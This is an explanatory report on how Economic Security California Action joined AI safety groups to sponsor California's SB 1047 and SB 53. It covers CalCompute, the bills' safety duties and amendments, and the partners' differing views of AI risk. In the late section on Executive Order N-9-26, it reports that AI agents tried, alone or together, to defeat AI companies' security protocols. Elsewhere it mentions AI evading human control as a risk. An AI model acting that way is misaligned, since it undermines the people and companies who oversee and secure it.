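# The Economic Security Project's coalition with AI safety groups on California AI bills

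## Who formed the coalition, and how did it come together?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

Most of the organisations that officially backed the bills worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The exception was Economic Security California Action (ESCAA), which belongs to a family of progressive groups that campaign against monopolies and for guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments with few or no conditions. ESCAA co-sponsored both bills alongside the AI safety groups. The part of the bills closest to its usual work was CalCompute,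 a proposed public cluster of computers on which researchers and startups could build AI.

### The partners

The national organisation in that family is the Economic Security Project. Its president, Natalie Foster, co-founded it. It became known for working with Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, on a trial of cash payments to the city's residents. *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* counts 130 such pilots since then, more than 30 of them in California, with 40,000 recipients in all. The Project also does antimonopoly work, including campaigns against large mergers and a network of allied groups called the California Antimonopoly Table. Its interest in AI comes from this work, because it fears that a few technology firms will entrench themselves in the new market as they did in earlier ones. It already supported public options, government-run services that compete with private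 ones, and holds up CalRx, the state's programme for producing affordable medicines, as a model. This made a state-run computing service a fairly natural proposal for it to support.

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA), not the Project itself, formally sponsored the bills. ESCAA is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, the Project's advocacy counterpart, according to its *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024). American charities may do only limited lobbying, so such groups often run their campaigns through a separate "action" body. Outsiders tend to mix up the names, and even Encode AI (2025), a fellow sponsor, called the group "Economic Security Action California".

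Teri Olle, ESCAA's director, spoke for it on both bills. The show notes for *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, a podcast interview with her, describe her as a lawyer who moved into advocacy, and the issues they list are hunger, women's representation in politics and bans on toxic chemicals, but not AI. When the state Senate passed SB 1047, Economic Security California Action (2024) published her hope that big advances in technology would serve the public and not only private profit. The group's statement on the later bill, *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (Economic Security California Action, 2025), was still mainly about public access to computing. Her work on AI was part of a wider campaign. Economic Security California Action (2025) announced that on 8 April 2025 she would testify for a ban on price-fixing software, the same day that a committee was due to pass SB 53.

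The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation founded by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Scott Alexander, a supporter of SB 1047, wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Hendrycks was running several lobbying efforts and many research projects at once, and also advising Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. Alexander presumed that the Center had supplied technical expertise for the bill. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, did much of the work of explaining the bill to the public.

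Encode began as Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur, who is its president. Alexander, writing after the veto, described it as four years old and made up of a thousand young people across every inhabited continent. Revanur welcomed SB 1047 as a bill that incorporated young people's views. By 2025 the group was also opposing a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. It says it led five open letters on the moratorium, representing more than 150 organisations.

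The Secure AI Project is the youngest partner and joined only for SB 53. Nick Beckstead wrote on his personal site, in *About Me* (2025), that he had "recently founded" it. He trained as a philosopher, worked as a grantmaker and then became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. The group develops and promotes policies to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Thomas Woodside, its co-founder and senior policy adviser, spoke for it during the campaign. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls it the "Safe AI Project" in one paragraph and uses the correct name in another.

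### What a sponsor does in Sacramento

In the California legislature, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes the bill or campaigns for it as its official backer. The legislator who introduces the bill, who would be called its sponsor in Congress, is called its author. Committee staff record the sponsors in the written analysis they prepare for each hearing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, ESCAA and Encode Justice.

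Sponsoring organisations have no vote, but they help draft the bill. Calvin gave an example in August 2024 in a podcast discussion, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. After the AI company Anthropic sent the legislature a letter asking for changes, Wiener's office and the co-sponsors worked through the requests with committee staff and accepted a good share of them, some in modified form. Sponsors also write joint letters to committees and recruit other supporters.

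How much power this gives them depends on the bill's author. Calvin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that some legislators leave the detail to their staff and to outside groups, but that he found Wiener "very deeply in the details" and keen to be sure that he agreed with the approach. Calvin had an interest in saying so, since critics suspected that activists had written the bill. Still, Wiener could argue thresholds, liability and amendments without help in long interviews, which supports Calvin's account.

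### How the partners met

Wiener was the link between them. He recalled in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*, a podcast interview, that he came to the subject through constituents at AI laboratories and startups who asked him to talk about safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons, and they told him that they worried about relying on the laboratories' non-binding pledges. In *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Wiener and all the bill's sponsors for the film, dates the senator's first conversations to March 2023. That fits Wiener's statement in August 2024, in Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, that he had started work a year and a half earlier.

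In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener published an outline, SB 294. It was an intent bill, which sets out what a legislator hopes to do and cannot move through the normal process at that stage of the year. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, promised safety testing, disclosure to the state, liability for foreseeable harm, and CalCompute, which it said built on a Stanford University proposal for a National Research Cloud. It named no sponsors and quoted two people from AI research groups and one venture investor, none of them from the organisations that later sponsored SB 1047.

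Calvin gave the fullest first-hand account. He said that after publishing the intent bill, Wiener "was looking for organisations to help make that into a reality". The senator contacted the Action Fund, ESCAA and Encode Justice, and they worked on "putting additional technical meat on the bones". Trazzi likewise writes that Wiener published the outline to gather co-sponsors. Wiener himself emphasises that he wanted reactions. He says he sent the link to venture capitalists and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back. The two purposes are compatible, and Wiener had reason to emphasise openness because opponents had accused him of working in secret.

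The three sponsors were in place by 8 February 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener's office named them in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* and quoted Revanur, Calvin and Olle. If Calvin has the order of events right, the coalition formed in the five months after the intent bill.

Alexander gives a different account. He wrote that the Economic Security Project was "a generic progressive nonprofit" that came up with the idea of CalCompute. "Apparently someone made some kind of deal", he wrote, and the group's wish list and the safety movement's went into a single bill. His sources were anonymous supporters of SB 1047. He does not name anyone who made the deal, and the word "apparently" suggests he was guessing.

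The intent bill also counts against him. It already contained both the safety rules and the public computing cluster when Wiener had announced no sponsors, and his office traced the cluster to Stanford. Olle's group could have spoken to Wiener before he published the bill, since his office said only that he had consulted experts in industry and academia. But neither he nor Calvin mentioned such a conversation when they told the story. It seems more likely that Wiener combined the two agendas himself and then found an organisation that cared about both.

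ESCAA probably did shape the CalCompute cluster after joining the coalition. The podcast notes credit Olle with a role in it. In September 2023, Wiener's office had described CalCompute as a facility for research into safe AI, open to researchers and smaller developers. By February 2024, the bill had added "community groups" to the list of users. It also required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and not to discriminate between customers. Those additions look like the work of people concerned about monopolies, but linking them to ESCAA is an inference from the timing. Nobody involved attributes them to ESCAA in these accounts.

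Calvin's account of how the coalition formed is the best available, but it is only a few sentences long. He gave it during a campaign, speaking for one of the groups that Wiener recruited. He did not say why Wiener thought of ESCAA, or whether its staff already knew the safety advocates. Olle's press statements explain what CalCompute was for, but not how her organisation came to join.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

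The alliance survived the veto. In January 2025, Foster's *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025) argued for public computing, under a headline that warned against letting three companies "hog the infrastructure". Newsom had appointed a working group of experts to advise on frontier AI, but Wiener did not wait for its report. He started SB 53 with the two parts of SB 1047 he considered least controversial, CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The new bill therefore included ESCAA's main interest from the start, while the safety groups had to wait until July for rules on publishing safety policies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025) recorded no timely opposition to the early version before the committee's April hearing.

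| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes the intent bill, SB 294 | Office of Senator Scott Wiener |
| 8 February 2024 | Wiener announces SB 1047 with three sponsors | Office of Senator Scott Wiener |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes SB 1047, 32 to 1 | Economic Security California Action |
| Late August 2024 | The Assembly passes it, 49 to 15, and the Senate approves the final version, 29 to 9 | Astral Codex Ten |
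| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Early 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | Frazier and colleagues |
| 8 April 2025 | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears SB 53 | California Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 9 July 2025 | Wiener announces amendments that add transparency rules for the largest developers | Encode AI |
| 13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53 | Economic Security California Action |
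| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a year to the day after the veto | Economic Security California Action |

Wiener, ESCAA and Encode returned with a new bill after SB 1047, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Committee staff in both the Senate and the California State Assembly listed ESCAA, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the new bill's sponsors. Nagar and Eaves (2025) are therefore only partly right when they write, in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, that the sponsors of SB 1047 "returned with a new bill".

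Neither Encode nor ESCAA gave a reason for the change in their 2025 statements. There was some continuity in personnel. Beckstead had come to the Secure AI Project from the Center for AI Safety, and Calvin, who had argued for SB 1047 on behalf of the Action Fund, was Encode's general counsel and vice president of state affairs by July 2025. Olle and Revanur still spoke for the same organisations as in February 2024.

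## What did each partner want, and what did the bills deliver?

The AI safety groups wanted the bills to impose legal duties on the companies that build frontier models: testing, written safety plans, the ability to shut a model down, liability for harm, and protection for employees who report dangers. ESCAA wanted CalCompute and fair terms for anyone who buys computing power or access to a model. Some of the safety duties have applied since January 2026. CalCompute has not started because its section of SB 53 takes effect only once the state sets money aside for it, and there is no sign that the state has.

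### The economic case for CalCompute

Building a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most researchers and startups have to rent from a cloud company. In her January 2025 article, Foster warned against leaving this infrastructure to three companies. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a community group that campaigns for CalCompute, quotes her comparison on its website: "Compute is the highway system of the AI revolution". The coalition adds that Microsoft gave OpenAI preferential access to its computers and Amazon did the same for Anthropic, so a new AI company depends on the goodwill of a few cloud firms. A public service with no profit motive could serve people those firms price out, much as the Postal Service does for mail.

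SB 1047 paired this public option with rules for private sellers, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that June. Developers that sold access to a covered model (one large enough for the bill to apply) and operators of large computing clusters each had to publish a uniform price list. Neither could engage in "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" over price or access, though cluster operators could offer free or cheap computing to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers.

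The price list was probably the more important part, since the ban on discrimination covered conduct that was already unlawful. A single public price would have made it harder for a cloud company to give a favoured laboratory a private deal. But neither the first nor the final version of SB 53 contained pricing rules. ESCAA got the public option from the two bills, but not the limits on private firms, which were aimed more directly at monopoly.

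CalCompute would also have been small compared with private clusters. New York's Empire AI, a similar computing project shared by universities, has $500 million over ten years. That averages $50 million a year, half the $100 million training cost above which SB 1047 would have covered a single model. A cluster of that size could help researchers and small companies considerably, but it could not compete with the largest developers. CalCompute is therefore easier to justify as a way to widen access to computing than as a check on market power.

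### SB 1047, the August changes and the veto

The safety half of SB 1047 applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Under the June 2024 version, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse before training began, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol that included tests. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes on its own, or a comparably grave harm.

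The developer could not release a model that carried such a risk. It had to report safety incidents to a new Frontier Model Division within 72 hours, and from 2028 it needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

In August 2024, after Anthropic's letter, the legislature softened the bill's standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. A developer no longer had to be able to vouch for the outcome, but only to take the precautions that a careful developer would take. The bill that passed, which AGORA's online archive of AI laws reproduces as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required yearly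 independent audits from 2026, two years before the June version would have required a certificate.

The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division but kept a regulator, the Board of Frontier Models. According to a summary of a later draft on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, the board would have the power to approve regulations before they took effect. The change to enforcement was probably a bigger loss for the safety groups. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could seek most penalties only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent danger, so a developer with a poor safety plan would have faced little financial risk until something went wrong.

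The plan for CalCompute also became more tentative. The June version of the bill required the Department of Technology to create the cluster and hire consultants to plan it. The later draft instead set up a consortium to write a framework by January 2026, and only if a budget act provided the money. SB 53 kept that condition.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In a passage of his veto message quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He thought the bill went beyond the evidence about what models could do and how fast they were improving. He also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as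 dangerous.

SB 53 did little to address that second complaint. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and may require another law.

### SB 53 grows and shrinks

The first version of SB 53 put no new safety duties on developers, but its whistleblower protections, which AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) reproduces, were strong. They covered contractors, unpaid advisers and company officers as well as employees, and required an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. If a worker showed that speaking up had contributed to a punishment, the company had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence"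 that it would have acted the same way anyway.

Meanwhile Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, was supplying the evidence he had asked for. Its draft recommendations, as listed by the non-profit news site CalMatters, included independent evaluation of advanced models, whistleblower protections, and considering whether companies should have to tell the government when they develop AI with dangerous capabilities. Wiener praised the draft and said it might influence SB 53. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June.

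Three weeks later Wiener added the transparency rules. The amended bill required the largest developers to publish a safety protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Assembly committee then proposed additions, including yearly outside audits from 2030 and a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut its model down. Staff pointed out that this last item required only disclosure. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep a working shutdown capability.

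By September, amendments had removed much of this, including the audits. The same committee listed the cuts in its analysis of the final text, also titled *SB 53* (2025), and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The full rules now applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million. Developers no longer had to publish assessments of the risks from models they used internally, but had to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

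The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. For comparison, the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to develop, and a higher one for a more expensive model.

Whistleblower protection also narrowed, no longer covering contractors or employees whose jobs do not involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

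| Aim | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and testing | Required, with "reasonable assurance" | Required, with "reasonable care" | None | Large developers publish and follow their own framework |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Required | None | Not required |
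| Outside audits | Certificate from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties on developers | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | Mostly after harm or imminent danger | Whistleblower lawsuits only | Up to $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, including contractors and advisers | Only for employees who work on safety risks |
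| CalCompute | State department to create it | Consortium to plan it, if funded | Consortium to plan it, if funded | Consortium to plan it, if funded |

### The safety duties in force

The safety groups kept mostly transparency requirements. A large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it, and must not make materially false statements about it. This partly answers the worry Wiener heard from constituents in 2023, that the laboratories' pledges were not binding, because the Attorney General can now sue a company for breaking its published promises. But the company still writes those promises, and the law sets no minimum for them.

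Supporters of this design see it as a way to collect evidence. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state should let them design their own safety practices and then check their claims. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They have a stake in the policy, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. They also leave some basic questions open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due at the start of 2027, so there is little public evidence yet on how well the checking works.

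Newsom has already moved towards stronger rules. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026), he credited SB 53 with setting baseline requirements but also cited revelations that AI agents had tried, alone or together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. He had just signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models for safety.

In November his administration proposed much more. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and after release, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included outside checks and shutdown capability, but the new proposal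 goes further by letting the state set the standards itself. These are only recommendations so far. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and the next governor and legislature will have to decide what to do with them.

### CalCompute without a budget

SB 53 provides for a consortium to write a framework for CalCompute, but even with full funding the bill would not pay for any computers. The consortium sits within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which runs much of the state's administration. It has 14 members, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The agency's secretary appoints eight academics and technical experts, the Speaker of the Assembly three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee three people from public interest groups. Their report is due on 1 January 2027. It must cover existing computing resources, costs and possible funding,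 governance, who may use the service, the technology workforce, any private partnerships, and the role of current public employees. CalCompute should be part of the University of California if possible.

The state does not appear to have provided any money in either of the two budgets since SB 53 was introduced. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, about three months after signing the 2025–26 budget. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition still said on its site that nobody could appoint the consortium until the legislature funded it. The coalition was collecting nominations for all 14 seats.

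The 2026–27 budget seems to have left the project out as well. Daniel Romo, who directs a volunteer effort to plan CalCompute, said so in StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) and dated the omission to a review in May. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), of 28 May, fits his account, as none of its 150 items is for CalCompute. Five are for GovOps, and the largest of those is $4 million a year for an education programme. The agenda is not the final budget, but GovOps was still suggesting ways to pay for CalCompute in November, which would be odd if the project already had an appropriation.

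Romo's group, which calls itself the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, decided not to wait. It is separate from the consortium in the law. Romo told StateScoop that his "independent community group" had formed the consortium itself and that GovOps "gave us their blessing". Its members include researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California, and New York's Empire AI is also taking part. StateScoop does not name ESCAA among the members.

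The group has very little money. In an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, where it calls itself CalCompute, it described itself as a non-profit and "not a government agency". It asked for $3,700 for AI language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power. It planned to finish the survey of existing resources and the cost analysis in September 2026, the work on governance in October, and the work on workforce and partnerships in December.

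In early December Romo still expected to deliver a report by 1 January. It would meet the law's deadline, but it would not be the report the law describes, because the people who were supposed to write that report have never been appointed. In August the state's register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, listed the January deadline and no filed report. A volunteer report may still be useful, particularly for showing who has computing power and who needs it, but it would not oblige the legislature to build anything.

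Echelman (2026), in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reports that some colleges are also moving ahead without CalCompute by building their own facilities and designing AI products to rival ChatGPT. The University of California and the community colleges are discussing expanding these alternatives while they continue to work with commercial providers. State agencies have a contract with Anthropic for its Claude assistant at half price. If the campuses keep building separately, California may end up with a fair amount of public computing but without the shared service for startups and community groups that was a large part of what ESCAA wanted.

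CalCompute's best prospect of funding is now a plan for safety testing. In November GovOps recommended a publicly owned cluster on which independent researchers could test advanced models and look for security risks. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to the independent organisations that assess them. Romo supports the plan, but he called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of what the project is for. If the surcharge funds the cluster and the state justifies it as a testing facility, safety researchers might well get priority over the startups and community groups that ESCAA had in mind.

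## How did the partners' accounts of AI risk differ?

ESCAA worried most that a handful of companies were making decisions about AI for everyone else. The safety groups worried about what the most capable models might do, or help someone do, regardless of who owned them. Both concerns are reasons to put binding rules on large developers, so the groups could support the same bill. ESCAA's concern is a much stronger reason for public computing than the safety groups' is, and in 2026 the partners mostly worked on different laws.

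### ESCAA and the question of who decides

*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, The Nation, 2024) quotes Olle's plainest version of the argument, that SB 1047 was about "Who decides what the safety standards are going to be". She said the people deciding at the time could "fit in a minivan", yet their choices had "massive societal impact". She had defended CalCompute on similar grounds in February 2024, saying in ABC 10's *State lawmaker proposes publicly owned 'CalCompute' for AI innovation* that commercial companies controlled most of the computing power behind large models, and that this "corporate concentration" shaped research and innovation.

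This argument does not depend on a forecast of disaster, because even if the people in the minivan chose wisely, nobody else would have had a say. American antitrust law has a long tradition of such reasoning. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later ESCAA bill, quotes Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in 1948 when the Supreme Court let U.S. Steel expand. Douglas wanted industrial power "scattered into many hands", and he thought it irrelevant that the people who held it were "not vicious men but respectable and social minded".

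In *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, a paper for the national Economic Security Project, Chao (2026) argues that the few firms that supply chips and cloud computing hold the power. Some of them also sell AI products, so they have a motive to cut off or overcharge customers who compete with them. Chao suggests requiring them to offer equal terms to similar customers, much as SB 1047's pricing rules would have done.

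The argument explains why the public should set the safety standards, but it is weaker on what those standards should contain. A legislature could decide democratically to ignore biological weapons, so ESCAA needed its partners for the content of the rules.

### The safety groups and what models could do

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that SB 1047 covered three kinds of risk, which he took from President Biden's executive order on AI: AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable very severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or cause havoc on its own and evade human control.

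Calvin's account of the risk depended little on who owned the model. He wanted the same duty of reasonable care to apply to open models, which anyone can download and modify, as to closed ones. He imagined a future Meta model, "Llama 7", that could easily find and exploit unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. Meta discovers this in testing, adds a safeguard and releases the model, but someone removes the safeguard for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta should not be able to disclaim all responsibility, because it could have foreseen the misuse. The same reasoning would apply to a university or a state agency that released such a model.

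Calvin did not claim to know that any of this would happen, but he said that even a few per cent chance of a very bad outcome justified some spending, as with house insurance. He argued that legislators who waited for clear proof would act too late, because AI was improving faster than they could pass laws. He also thought liability suited this uncertainty, since a company whose models caused no harm would owe nothing. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that companies would have to pay for testing either way. Calvin put the cost of compliance at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or $1 million to $9 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

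Like Olle, Calvin distrusted the companies' incentives. He described safety as a collective action problem, in which companies under competitive pressure will put speed and profit ahead of caution unless the government intervenes. In this account competition adds to the danger, whereas ESCAA sees it as part of the solution. An antitrust policy that turned three leading laboratories into ten would spread power more widely, but it might also speed up the race that Calvin feared. Neither he nor Olle discussed this conflict in these interviews, and SB 1047 did not require them to, since its pricing rules were a modest step towards more competition.

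### Safety testing and CalCompute

Both arguments support mandatory testing. For the safety groups, a test can reveal a dangerous capability while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. The law has to require testing because a company can drop a voluntary promise when a rival is about to release something. For ESCAA, a legal requirement means that a few people at AI companies no longer decide alone whether to test and what counts as safe enough.

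The two arguments lead to different views on who should design the tests. In 2024 Anthropic proposed that developers write safety plans as they saw fit, and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. A safety advocate could accept that if the threat of liability produced good plans. By ESCAA's argument, the proposal is flawed even if the plans are good, because the companies still set the standards. Lovely reports that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. ESCAA supported SB 53 even though it has the same flaw, since developers write their own frameworks.

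Testing could also have worked against ESCAA's aims by raising costs for small rivals. Calvin said that such criticism led Wiener to add the bill's cost threshold, which also suited the safety groups. Calvin said that if someone could build a very dangerous model for $10,000, it would spread regardless of California's liability law.

ESCAA's argument supports CalCompute directly, since the cluster would give people outside the large companies some say in what AI is for. The safety argument supports a narrower version for safety researchers, who need computing power to test models independently. California State Assembly staff described the cluster in 2025 as supporting "AI research and safety testing". But the safety argument gives little reason to open the cluster to startups and community groups.

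Wider access could even add to the danger, if the danger depends on how many people can build or alter a harmful model. Someone who could not afford to strip the safeguards from an open model might do it on a public cluster's subsidised machines. Calvin said he respected the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who believes the world improves when everyone can use, study and build on AI. He disagreed with Howard about extreme cases, such as a model that could shut down the electric grid. Otherwise, he was enthusiastic about open models and expected those below the bill's threshold to keep getting better.

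The added risk seems small at any scale California has discussed. The cluster would be a poor place to train a frontier model, and the state could screen its users. Safety concerns therefore give little reason to support or oppose the CalCompute that ESCAA wanted, and would become a reason to oppose it only if dangerous capabilities could be developed with little compute. That may be why the subject came up so little. In more than an hour of discussion about SB 1047, neither Calvin nor Rodriguez mentioned CalCompute.

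### Catastrophe, extinction and the veto

Opponents often described SB 1047 as being about science fiction. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote that it seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Wiener, Olle and Revanur all told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophe than on human extinction, which is a much higher threshold. That claim was useful to them at the time, but the bill's definition of critical harm supports it. Catastrophe and extinction differ mostly in scale, though, and loss of human control, the third of Calvin's risks, is also central to most arguments that AI could cause extinction.

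The partners' differences are easier to see in what they published on 29 September 2024, the day of the veto. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists the risks as cyberattacks on infrastructure; chemical, nuclear and biological weapons; and automated crime. Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warned that AI might soon disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons.

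Olle named no such event in her paragraph of the same release. She blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry" that wanted to keep "a hands-off regulatory environment and exponential profit margins". Nobody in the joint release mentioned CalCompute.

ESCAA's own statement, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), repeats Olle's attack on the industry, and its subheading gives CalCompute the same prominence as "basic safety guardrails". Olle added that the public remained "at the mercy of Big Tech" and that California had missed a chance to lead by "democratizing access to the technology". The statement still makes the safety case, describing the bill as a safeguard against "extreme harm", and Olle listed protecting Californians among the things the state had failed to do.

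Wiener's statement in the joint release drew on both accounts of AI risk, calling for "oversight of massive corporations" before a catastrophe happened. He also said that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. Olle made the same complaint in ESCAA's statement, and Calvin had told 80,000 Hours that the bill's purpose was to turn such commitments into law. The partners probably agreed most strongly that voluntary commitments were not enough, and they could agree on this without agreeing on which danger mattered most.

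### Present and future harms

Some researchers in AI ethics, who study the harm that AI already does, object to the emphasis on extreme risk. Shortly before Wiener announced SB 1047, Jacobin magazine quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She called talk of existential risk "a play to take all the air out of the room" and to prevent meaningful action now.

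Revanur answered this kind of criticism in a conversation with Lovely in August 2024. She urged people to reject "this false choice between focusing on short term & long term risks" and recognise that they all faced the same "power-seeking AI companies". Her position is strikingly close to Olle's, given that she is the president of a safety group.

Her reply answers part of the charge, since AI can do harm now and still do much worse later. The industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047 also makes it hard to see talk of catastrophic risk as simply a way for companies to avoid regulation. But campaigns still compete for legislators' time. Rodriguez raised a similar concern when she asked Calvin whether the bill was using up limited political will. He thought political capital was more like a muscle that grows with use, and pointed out that the campaign had won new allies such as SEIU, a large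 service workers' union. He admitted that the opposition had been growing stronger too.

ESCAA's experience suggests that a group can work on frontier models and price-fixing software at the same time. It campaigned against price-fixing software while it sponsored SB 53, and California enacted both SB 53 and AB 325 in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, AB 325 clarified that using a common pricing algorithm to further a price-fixing conspiracy breaks state antitrust law. However, we can't infer from one group's success in one year what legislators would otherwise have done with the time they spent on frontier models.

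### ESCAA's agenda in 2026

If two years of shared campaigning had changed how ESCAA thought about AI, its later policy papers would be a natural place to find the change. There is little sign of it. Economic Security California Action's *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians*, from April 2026, sets five priorities:

- stronger laws against monopoly
- public technology infrastructure, including money for CalCompute
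- an end to surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to charge each customer a different price
- making data centres pay the full cost of their energy and water
- rights for workers over the algorithms that set their pay and discipline them.

The paper praises California's record on technology at some length, but mentions SB 53 only as the law that created CalCompute. Chao's national paper from the same month also cites SB 53 only for CalCompute. She proposes direct cash transfers to provide an income floor for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and warns that employers should not use such payments to justify replacing people. Neither paper discusses weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure or loss of control. ESCAA may not have changed its mind about SB 53's safety rules, since both papers are about economic policy, but it did not repeat its case for those rules in either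 one.

Olle still distrusted company promises. OpenAI had just published proposals, some close to ESCAA's own ideas, that included a public wealth fund and labour rights. She told Politico, in *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026), that she had not yet seen the company contribute to the kinds of policies it was suggesting.

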